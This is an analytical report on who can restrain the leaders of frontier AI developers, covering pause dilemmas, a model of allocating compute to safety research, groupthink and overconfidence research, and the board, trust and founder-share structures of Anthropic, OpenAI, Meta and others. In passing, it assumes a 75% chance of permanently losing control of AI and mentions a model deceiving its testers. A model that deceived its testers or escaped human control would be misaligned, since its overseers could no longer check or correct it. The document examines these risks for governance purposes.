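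Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that he does not believe anyone can scale AI safely, and that the people doing it "are doing something wrong". He wants the leading companies to stop using their computing power to improve models. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's January essay, criticizes even the "responsible one" among AI leaders for offering only the prospect of "a slight moderation".

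Anthropic's answer is that one developer stopping alone would achieve little, which is also the reason it gave when it dropped its promise to pause. In a June 2026 post reported by Dawn, the company wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers to agree on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it.

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July, AI leaders were coming to agree that AI progress might soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each gains by pressing on, whatever the other does. Holding back is harder still because developers have to outpace competitors to earn a return on their spending. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend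 more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years.

Leaders' sincerity about the dilemma can be tested by how they respond to rules that bind every developer. A leader who races only because of rivals should welcome such a rule and slow down once it takes effect, while one who uses rivals as an excuse should find fault with every such rule. Amodei signed the July letter from AI employees. According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Critics replied, according to The AI Daily Brief, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. That objection is weak if the dilemma is real, because a company can consistently want a rule for everyone and refuse to go first. But signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and the harder test will come when a specific law would end Anthropic's lead.

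### Whose chips should pay for safety?

A leader who decides to do more safety research needs chips for it, and nearly all of a developer's chips already have other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two main options, which are to take chips from serving customers or from capability research.

Gan's imaginary developer initially devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. It takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts, and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and does not present them as estimates.

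Some of the danger grows with each month that a powerful model is in use, and some comes from each step up in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both from then on. A regulator divides the compute to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, but it must limit how much service customers lose and can't delay any advance by more than 12 months.

Moving chips from capability research to safety work slows the development of AI, while moving them from customers does not. The slowdown gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also lengthens exposure to existing models. On balance, a unit of compute taken from research reduces the danger 25% more than one taken from customers. Taking compute from research also hurts customers, though less obviously, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free once capability research has finished.

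The better source of compute for the extra safety work therefore depends on how many of those freed chips customers could use. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the 18 months, the extra safety work should use compute that would otherwise serve them. Below that threshold, it should also take compute from capability research.

In the main case, customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received from the service over the 18 months. The table shows what different plans achieve when customers bear the loss.

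| Plan | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No extra safety research | 75% |
| Safety gets a constant 14.8% of compute | 58% |
| Safety gets over a third at first, then less | 51% |

Early safety work helps more because it protects against everything that follows, and customers give up less for it because there is less compute at the start. Letting the regulator also cut capability research improves the best result by less than one percentage point. If the starting risk is 25%, the third plan lowers it to 14%.

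If the starting risk is 75%, even the best of these plans leaves about a 50% chance of catastrophe. Reducing that chance to between 15% and 21% would require customers to give up about 69% of the value of their service, along with cuts to capability research. A leader who believed the 75% figure and accepted Gan's other assumptions would have to sacrifice far more than any developer has so far.

Extra safety compute should come from capability research only if that research takes more than 64% of compute at the start, because cutting it then causes less delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. He therefore concludes that the extra compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research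 share could be below 64%.

Gan's conclusion also depends on his assumption about how quickly extra service loses value to customers. If the value levels off faster than in his main case, capability research should be profitable no matter how many of the freed chips customers could use.

Unlike the regulator in Gan's model, a real leader has shares and competitors. Anthropic states in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded its supply. Gan infers that the company uses chips for research that could have earned revenue from customers, so it must value the research more than the lost revenue, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. A leader with those priorities would be most reluctant to take chips from research, which is where Gan thinks they should come from.

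### How an organisation talks itself out of bad news

The beliefs that justify a small safety budget are convenient for a leader to hold. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) built a mathematical model of how people in an organisation can ignore a warning together, even if nobody tells them to.

In the model, everyone works on a joint project and sees the same bad news about it. Each person can accept the news and stop working, or explain it away and carry on. Explaining it away lets people stay hopeful while they wait for the result, but leads to worse decisions.

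Whether a person faces bad news depends on what their colleagues do, because they share the consequences. In a sports team, a teammate's excessive optimism usually helps, which makes the facts easier to face. In a bank that is buying worthless loans, colleagues who ignore the warnings increase the eventual losses. The facts then become more painful to face, so more people ignore them. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

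He derives a condition under which the same group, with the same facts, could settle into either realism or denial, provided that its members' need for hope is neither too weak nor too strong. The chance of bad news, multiplied by the gap between the project's good and bad values, must be smaller than the share of each person's result that depends on others, multiplied by the size of the bad value. Suppose the project is worth 1 if the news is good and −2 if it is bad. If bad news has a 10% chance, the condition is 0.1 × 3 < share × 2, so more than 15% of each person's result must depend on others. If the chance is 20%, the share must exceed 30%, so denial is easier to sustain when disaster is less likely.

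Bénabou concludes that the organisations most at risk have new and complex technology, usually make money, and face a small chance of ruin. Their members also find it hard to leave. Frontier AI developers fit the first part of this description well. Their researchers can easily get jobs elsewhere, but many own shares in their employer, and changing jobs would not protect anyone from a global catastrophe.

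The model also predicts that beliefs spread from managers to workers. Workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's mistakes, while a worker's mistakes rarely do the manager much harm, so workers have more reason to adopt the manager's view of bad news than the manager has to adopt theirs.

AI leaders who talk openly about extinction acknowledge that AI is dangerous. If Bénabou's theory applies to them, their wishful belief is more likely to be about their own company, such as a belief that its methods work or that it is more careful than its rivals. In the spending model, such a belief raises k and cuts the budget while p stays at 20%. The theory predicts that staff will share their leader's confidence in the company's safety work, and that staff at several rival developers will each consider their own employer the most responsible. An anonymous survey across companies could test both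 predictions.

Public evidence about AI developers only partly fits the theory. Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, openly admitted that the company has no plan for superintelligence, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training after the July incidents. People in deep denial would be unlikely to do either.

The theory has limited support. Bénabou cited experiments in which people who learned how their intelligence ranked against others' adjusted their beliefs less after bad news than after good news. For organisations, he relied on case studies and official inquiries, and noted that nobody had yet formally studied such thinking within a firm.

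### What bankers did with their own homes

The 2008 financial crisis offers a more direct test of what insiders believed. Banks had sold investors securities made from risky home loans, and many people later assumed the bankers knew house prices would collapse. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, checked whether these bankers had protected their own money.

The researchers used public records to trace the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business, drawn mostly from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. They compared these managers with 400 financial analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. The table shows what homeowners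 in each group did in 2005.

| Group | Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 owners | Second homes and moves to a more expensive home, per 100 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Securitisation managers | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| Financial analysts | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Lawyers | 6.0 | 8.2 |

The managers sold fewer homes and bought more than the analysts or the lawyers did. After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the 2005 gap in purchases between managers and analysts was unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps in 2004 and 2006 were smaller and could have been due to chance, as could the 2005 gap between managers and lawyers. Over the decade, the managers' homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the other two groups.

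Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of Cheng and colleagues' study "somewhat flimsy", because people who had bet against the housing market also bought large houses. A rich person may want a mansion whatever happens to its price. The study partly addresses this by comparing the managers with other well-paid professionals, but the managers' incomes had risen faster. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the managers bought more cautiously relative to their incomes, although the income data were poor. The managers also sold many of their boom-time homes in 2007–2009, which suggests they had not planned for a fall.

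The study is also limited because it covers mid-level managers, not chief executives, and its data don't show whether they had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing shares. Nor can it distinguish wishful thinking from an honest mistake that well-informed people could have made. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng said the better question was whether bankers "got caught up in the hype", which may have blinded them to the warning signs.

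Researchers could run a similar test at AI developers by checking whether the staff who work most closely with new models sell their shares sooner than colleagues in sales or administration. They should if they know of a flaw that could ruin the company. The test would not show whether staff expect extinction, because someone who expects everyone to die gains little by selling, except the chance to spend the money first. Career sacrifices, such as Coxon's departure from the industry, are better evidence of that belief.

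If AI developers resemble the banks, the people who work most closely with the models will be no more cautious with their own money and careers than anyone else at the company. A board should then be wary of treating their confidence as evidence that the models are safe.

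## Who can overrule the leaders of AI developers?

A board that doubts its chief executive's judgement can act only if it has the power to overrule or dismiss them. Many founders hold enough votes to prevent this, and founders still run OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. Research on ordinary companies suggests that founders are also more prone to overconfidence than chief executives hired by boards.

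### Are founders more overconfident?

Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen compared founder CEOs with professional CEOs in *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident Than Professional CEOs?* (2017), using companies in the S&P 1500, an index that covers all but the smallest US companies. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in conference calls with investors. They were also more likely to issue profit forecasts that turned out too high, and their use of stock options implied that they thought their companies' shares were undervalued.

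The forecasts are the most convincing of these measures because anyone can compare them with the profits that followed. A founder who sounds cheerful on Twitter may just be a good salesperson, and one who keeps stock options may know something that investors don't. Neither explanation fits a forecast that was too high, although some founders may have exaggerated on purpose.

The study covers only founders whose companies grew large and who kept their jobs. Success may have taught them to trust their own judgement over other people's. Leaders of AI developers have had a similar experience, since they bet early on a technology that many experts doubted. But the study measured confidence about profits, not about accidents.

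Overconfidence may also be part of what makes founders useful. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found in 2009 that large US companies run by their founders spent more on research than others and gave investors better returns.

### What happens when founders have extra votes?

A company with dual-class shares gives some shares more votes than others. Suppose a founder owns 13 of every 100 shares, each with ten votes, and the public owns the other 87, with one vote each. The founder casts 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%, but bears only 13% of any loss in the company's value.

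Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied this gap between votes and ownership at US companies in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009). Where the gap was wider, chief executives received higher pay and were more likely to make acquisitions that reduced the company's value. An extra dollar of cash held by the company was also worth less to outside shareholders, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it.

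Some evidence favours dual-class shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The voting structure may not have caused the difference, because investors are more willing to accept weak voting rights from a company they badly want to own.

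Research by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste suggests that companies with dual-class shares tend to start out with a higher valuation than similar companies but lose that advantage within about a decade. A founder's vision may be most valuable when a company is young, but the founder's extra votes can last for their whole career. Many large investors therefore want extra votes to expire after seven years or less.

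All these studies measured value to shareholders. A founder could use extra votes to spend more on safety than shareholders want, which would count as waste in such a study. The research is therefore better evidence that extra votes let founders ignore other people than that the votes make companies dangerous.

### OceanGate and the Titan submersible

Stockton Rush, co-founder and chief executive of the small American company OceanGate, is an extreme case of a founder whom nobody could stop. He built a submersible called Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed during a dive, killing Rush and the four others on board. The US Coast Guard concluded in its August 2025 report that the deaths were preventable. It blamed the company's design, inspection and maintenance of Titan, a toxic workplace culture, and gaps in regulation.

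Rush had plenty of warnings. He made the hull mainly from carbon fibre, which had little record of use at such depths, and chose not to have an independent body certify it. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, listed his safety concerns in an inspection report, and OceanGate fired him. That March, more than three dozen people in the submersible industry signed a letter warning that the company's approach could end in catastrophe. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang as Titan came up from a dive, and data from sensors on the hull changed afterwards. OceanGate made more dives, and the Coast Guard concluded that layers of the hull had already begun to separate before those dives.

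Staff who objected could lose their jobs, and the company's board did not restrain Rush. OceanGate avoided the usual rules by calling its customers "mission specialists" instead of passengers and by diving in international waters. Lochridge complained to OSHA but dropped the complaint after OceanGate sued him. The Coast Guard found that OSHA had been slow to act and that the government had missed a chance to intervene early.

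Rush often piloted Titan himself, so he had more to lose from an accident than any investor. He seems to have misjudged the danger, like Carla in the first section. Making leaders share a risk can restrain those who know about the danger and accept it, but it does little when they don't believe the danger exists.

OceanGate is a single company, and it is well known only because its submersible failed. Some founders have ignored experts and been right, and nobody investigates them. An AI developer has far more staff, investors and public attention than OceanGate had. But like OceanGate, it builds new technology that no inspector has to approve before use.

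### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic has the most complicated structure of any developer. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

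In its October prospectus, Anthropic set out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
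| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The votes attached to the single Class F share decide shareholder proposals and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The share carries no right to profits, and the company cannot dilute it by issuing more shares. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

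The founders' share of the company is much smaller than their share of the votes. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general votes. This gap between ownership and votes is wider than at most companies with dual-class shares.

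According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), seven founders jointly control the Class F share, and any four of them can decide how to vote it. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not one of them. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, so a serious disagreement among them would hand the decision to outside investors.

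The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders as members. It has no fixed end date, so it could last for decades. If only three founders remained and Dario and Daniela Amodei were two of them, they would be a majority and could together control the general votes.

Once the share lapses, the board will split into three groups, with one group facing election each year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that companies once used this arrangement to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs more than one annual election to replace most of the board.

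### What can the trust do?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors and can remove them. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. If those four directors agreed, they could outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk face no equivalent risk.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its power over the board slowly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* describes a time when the trust elected only one of five directors and was due to elect more later. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in October that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Daniela Amodei and the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the company's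 charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. While the seat was empty, the trust's directors could not have outvoted him on whether to release a model.

Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). But they receive advance notice of some major actions, such as handing a very capable model to someone else, so that their directors can object.

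It is less clear who could stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, says he does not think he has seen any explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such a decision. The board could still give an order, and it has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both joined the board through the trust.

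The trust's independence depends on the people in it. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". By late October four of the five seats were held by Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. These trustees would probably notice if the company were badly run, but they might have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

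### When can the founders override the trust?

The founders' 50.1% does not let them choose or remove the trust's directors, because Class F has no vote on those seats. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust only if the employees, who vote through Class E, join them. On that reading, the override ends when the founders' share lapses, and he expects the trust to run the company after that.

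Mowshowitz's summary of the filing does not give the required majorities. If half of the employees' votes were enough, a popular chief executive could probably win within days, but if the rule required four-fifths, a fairly small group of worried employees could protect the trust.

Before the listing, the threat to the trust came from investors. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of them could terminate it. loops could not find this power in Anthropic's charter, which required the trust's consent to convert its special share, and suspected that the power was in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement by early October. The prospectus suggests that the most important power over the trust has moved from investors to people who work at the company.

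This may protect the trust from shareholders who want faster profits, but it weakens the trust in a dispute with a leader whom the staff admire. Employees own shares too, and they may believe in their employer's methods for the reasons Bénabou describes. But 533 Anthropic employees signed the July letter in favour of pacing AI development, so staff would not necessarily side with a founder who wanted to go faster.

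Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation adds a weaker constraint. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the company's duty to the public, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model could not use that law to challenge the board's priorities.

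### What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman?

On paper, OpenAI's directors had more power over their chief executive in 2023 than almost any board in the industry has now. A six-person nonprofit board controlled the company, which had no founder shares and gave its investors no vote. On 17 November four of the directors removed Altman, who was also on the board, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

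The directors who dismissed Altman had given Microsoft, the largest investor, almost no warning and the staff little explanation. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees also stood to lose money, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter too.

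Altman returned to OpenAI four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but they needed employees to run the company afterwards, and those employees wanted him back. Employees could revolt in a similar way at any developer whose researchers can easily find work elsewhere. In effect, Anthropic's Class E share gives employees a formal vote in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's staff settled by threatening to resign.

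The episode is only an indirect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Employees would also find it much easier to accept one blocked release than a new chief executive. A board with clear test results and a plan to explain them might have kept more of the staff's support.

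### Who can overrule Altman now?

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it but can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even when a model meets the company's own thresholds. No other leading American developer has published such an explicit veto power.

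Stokel-Walker describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. An internal group of staff first assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether it is safe enough to release, and the committee can step in if it disagrees. The committee is supposed to check Altman's judgement, but he or his designee makes the initial decision, and the committee probably gets most of its information about a model from his employees.

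Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they are responsible for its commercial success. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the company's board without a vote.

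Christiano's arrival gives the committee someone who can judge technical evidence for himself and knows from his time at OpenAI how its researchers operate. But he is only one member, and as an observer he can't vote on who runs the company. Aprill points out that OpenAI is required to publish very little about its governance, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the arrangement works.

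The agreement with California may not be permanent either. One critic told Fortune that if the structure kept OpenAI from getting a good price for its shares, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Meta, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, so he can outvote all other shareholders combined. He can replace any director, so directors who tried to dismiss him would probably lose their seats first. No trust or foundation chooses any of Meta's directors.

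In 2019, after a privacy scandal, the US Federal Trade Commission limited Mark Zuckerberg's control over privacy at Facebook by requiring the company to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. Zuckerberg could not remove the committee's members with his own votes, because dismissal required a supermajority larger than his share. The same approach could work for a safety committee, but no regulator has ordered one.

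Musk's AI company belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Deccan Chronicle reports that SpaceX's dual-class shares give him significant voting power. According to filings with the US communications regulator earlier in the decade, he held more than three-quarters of the votes. That share has probably changed since, but he would have had to give up a large part of it to lose his majority. The AI company was once a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, but it dropped that status in 2024 without announcing it. A founder with enough votes can therefore remove a legal commitment as well as a director.

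Google DeepMind has no independent board. Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai, and Pichai answers to Alphabet's directors. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, so they could replace those directors if they agreed. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would make the unit more independent, partly because they did not want one company to control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended the talks in 2021.

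Pichai is also responsible for the profits of a huge company, so he may be as likely to overrule Kavukcuoglu for being too cautious as for being too careless.

Microsoft has the most conventional governance of the six. Each share has one vote, nobody has a controlling stake, and the board can dismiss Satya Nadella. The table compares who has the final say at each company.

| Developer | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the leader | Who can block a release |
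|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | The board | Management or the board |
| OpenAI | The foundation | The board | Altman or the foundation's safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly Page and Brin | Pichai | Google's management or Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | In practice, only Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | Probably Musk | In practice, probably only Musk | Musk |
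| Microsoft | All shareholders | The board | Management or the board |

Amodei and Altman, who have both accepted some delays, are easier to remove than Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies came last among the American developers in the AI Safety Index. With so few companies, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. Leaders who worry about AI may also be more willing to accept limits on their own power.

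### Does founder control protect safety?

Supporters of founder control argue that investors are a larger threat to safety than founders are, because delaying a model costs investors money now, while the accident it might prevent would mostly harm other people. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, described Anthropic's structure as a way to serve the common good while "insulating its leaders from market forces". Eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced the six-week delay to its next model. Investors who disliked the decision had no realistic way to vote him out.

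Takeovers are another danger. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, he offered so much more than the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. A public benefit corporation can consider other factors, and a founder with a majority of the votes can refuse to sell.

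The argument against founder control is that it lets leaders persist in their mistakes as easily as in their caution. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that people in Silicon Valley live in "echo chambers" and "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". If she is right, the founders most likely to be wrong are also sincere, so they will use their votes to defend their mistakes. Investors are an imperfect check on them, but they have their own reasons to fear a disaster that would destroy the company.

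A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a developer faces 100 decisions about models that are in fact too dangerous to release, and the founder recognises the danger in some cases and wants to hold those models back. Without founder control, investors would force a release in 30% of those cases. Investors or other outsiders would stop a release in 50% of the cases where the founder missed the danger.

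| Founder | Dangerous releases with founder control | Dangerous releases without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises 90 of the 100 dangers | 10 | 32 |
| Recognises 30 of the 100 dangers | 70 | 44 |

Founder control prevents 22 dangerous releases under the first founder and adds 26 under the second. If outsiders have a chance a of overriding a cautious founder and a chance b of stopping a careless one, founder control reduces dangerous releases when the founder recognises more than b/(a + b) of the dangers. Here a is 0.3 and b is 0.5, so the threshold is about 63%.

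The threshold depends as much on the outsiders as on the founder. If investors could spot only one in ten of the founder's mistakes, the threshold would drop to 0.1/0.4, or 25%, and even a mediocre founder would be safer in charge. Investors in AI may be in this position today, since they know much less about models than the people who build them. Better public test results would raise b and weaken the case for founder control.

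Nobody knows how many dangers a particular founder would recognise, and the founder is the worst placed to judge. Research on overconfidence gives some reason to expect that founders would recognise fewer than they believe. A founder who deserves trust at 40 may also no longer deserve it at 60, after years of praise and wealth. Anthropic's founder share would still be in force at that point if two other founders had stayed.

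A company can have both founder control and outside checks. A body that can block a release but not order one makes a founder's mistakes more likely to be corrected, without giving investors a new way to override the founder's caution. OpenAI's safety committee has roughly this power, although OpenAI has no founder with a majority of votes. Anthropic's trust has broader power, because the directors it elects could dismiss Amodei for being too cautious or too reckless.

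The people who guard a company's mission can make mistakes too. In Fortune, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried criticised such guardians because nobody can easily remove them. At Anthropic, the other trustees would be mainly responsible for replacing a trustee who was careless or had come under the company's influence.

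## Which checks restrain overconfident leaders?

A leader who wrongly believes that a danger is under control will rarely ask for a second opinion, so someone else has to offer one. Other industries rely on independent directors, risk officers, inspectors, courts and employees to do this. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these checks, though usually on profits, bank losses or everyday injuries. To stop a bad decision in time, whoever checks the leader needs independent information, the power to block the decision, and a job the leader can't take away.

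### Independent directors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act and new stock exchange rules required most listed US companies to have a majority of independent directors, meaning people who have no job at the company and no significant business with it. Some companies already complied and others had to change their boards, so researchers could compare the two groups.

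In *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015) used the reform to test whether independent directors restrain overconfident chief executives. A 2014 working-paper version, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, covers about 22,000 company-years from 1992 to 2012 and measures overconfidence mainly from stock options. Before the reform, overconfident chief executives invested more aggressively than others. Afterwards, they brought their spending closer to the industry norm and exposed their companies to less risk. Their acquisitions turned out better, and their companies' profits and market value rose.

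Suppose, for illustration, that companies with overconfident leaders used to invest 9% of their assets a year. After the reform, those that had to change their boards cut this to 7%, while those that already complied cut it to 8.5%. Other events can explain half a percentage point of the two-point cut, and the new directors probably explain the remaining 1.5. In the real data, the changes did not appear at companies that already complied. The act's other measures, such as harsher penalties for fraud, applied to those companies too, so the new directors are the more likely cause.

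The rise in profits may partly reflect accounting choices, because overconfident chief executives continued to manage their reported earnings after the reform. But a 2013 study by Adam Kolasinski and Xu Li also found that strong, independent boards helped overconfident chief executives avoid bad acquisitions. The study classified executives as overconfident if they bought their own company's shares and lost money on them. These executives also made better acquisitions after a personal trading loss, which suggests that painful experience corrects overconfidence, but leaders can't rely on learning this way where the first mistake could be catastrophic.

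Both studies concern shareholders' money, and a board that limits spending may also limit useful spending. In Banerjee and colleagues' separate study of workplace accidents, the safety advantage of overconfident leaders shrank after 2002. This is consistent with those leaders buying safer equipment until their new boards made them buy less.

US stock exchanges require listed AI developers to have independent directors on their audit committees. They also require a majority of the board to be independent, but exempt any company where one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. Independent directors may also lack technical expertise. They can judge an acquisition from the accounts, but may need the company's own researchers to explain whether a model is deceiving its testers.

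### Risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer measures the dangers in its lending and trading and is supposed to object when they grow too large. In a 2013 paper, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested whether this works, using 72 large US banking groups from 1995 to 2010. They scored each group on whether it had such an officer, whether the officer was a top executive, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also scored how experienced its risk committee's directors were and how often the committee met.

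Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk the next. This is more relevant to AI than most research on chief executives because it concerns large losses on bad days. But a cautious bank might choose both safe loans and a powerful risk officer, so the officer may explain only part of the difference.

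Who the risk officer reports to also seems to matter. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks did better in the financial crisis if the risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. The case of the British bank HBOS suggests why. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, warned that its sales culture was getting out of control and lost his job in 2004. His replacement came from sales and had never managed risk, and HBOS needed a rescue four years later. The bank denied that it had dismissed Moore for his warnings, and an accounting firm that investigated agreed.

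A company can also leave the job of chief risk officer empty. Silicon Valley Bank had none for about eight months of 2022, and it collapsed the following March.

Few AI developers describe an equivalent in their safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks left it unclear who could veto a decision. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is also one of the seven co-founders who control the company's founder share. He would score very well for seniority, but he is a poor check on the founders' shared beliefs because he is a founder himself.

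### Inspectors from outside

The best evidence for any check comes from a natural experiment in California. For years the state's workplace safety regulator inspected some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the regulator had not chosen. In 2012 they reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Because the regulator chose at random, more careful management cannot explain the difference.

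Inspection also seems to reduce financial risk. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found that US banks that received more attention from government supervisors made safer loans than similar banks, yet grew as fast and earned as much.

Those inspectors had legal authority that BP's independent monitor lacked. After the Texas City explosion, the Baker Panel asked BP's board to hire a monitor for at least five years to report on process safety at its US refineries. BP appointed Duane Wilson, who had served on the panel. He could report unfinished work but could not make BP finish it. In October 2009, more than two years into his term, OSHA proposed a record fine of $87 million because BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City. Six months later the Deepwater Horizon exploded, but Wilson's job did not cover drilling rigs.

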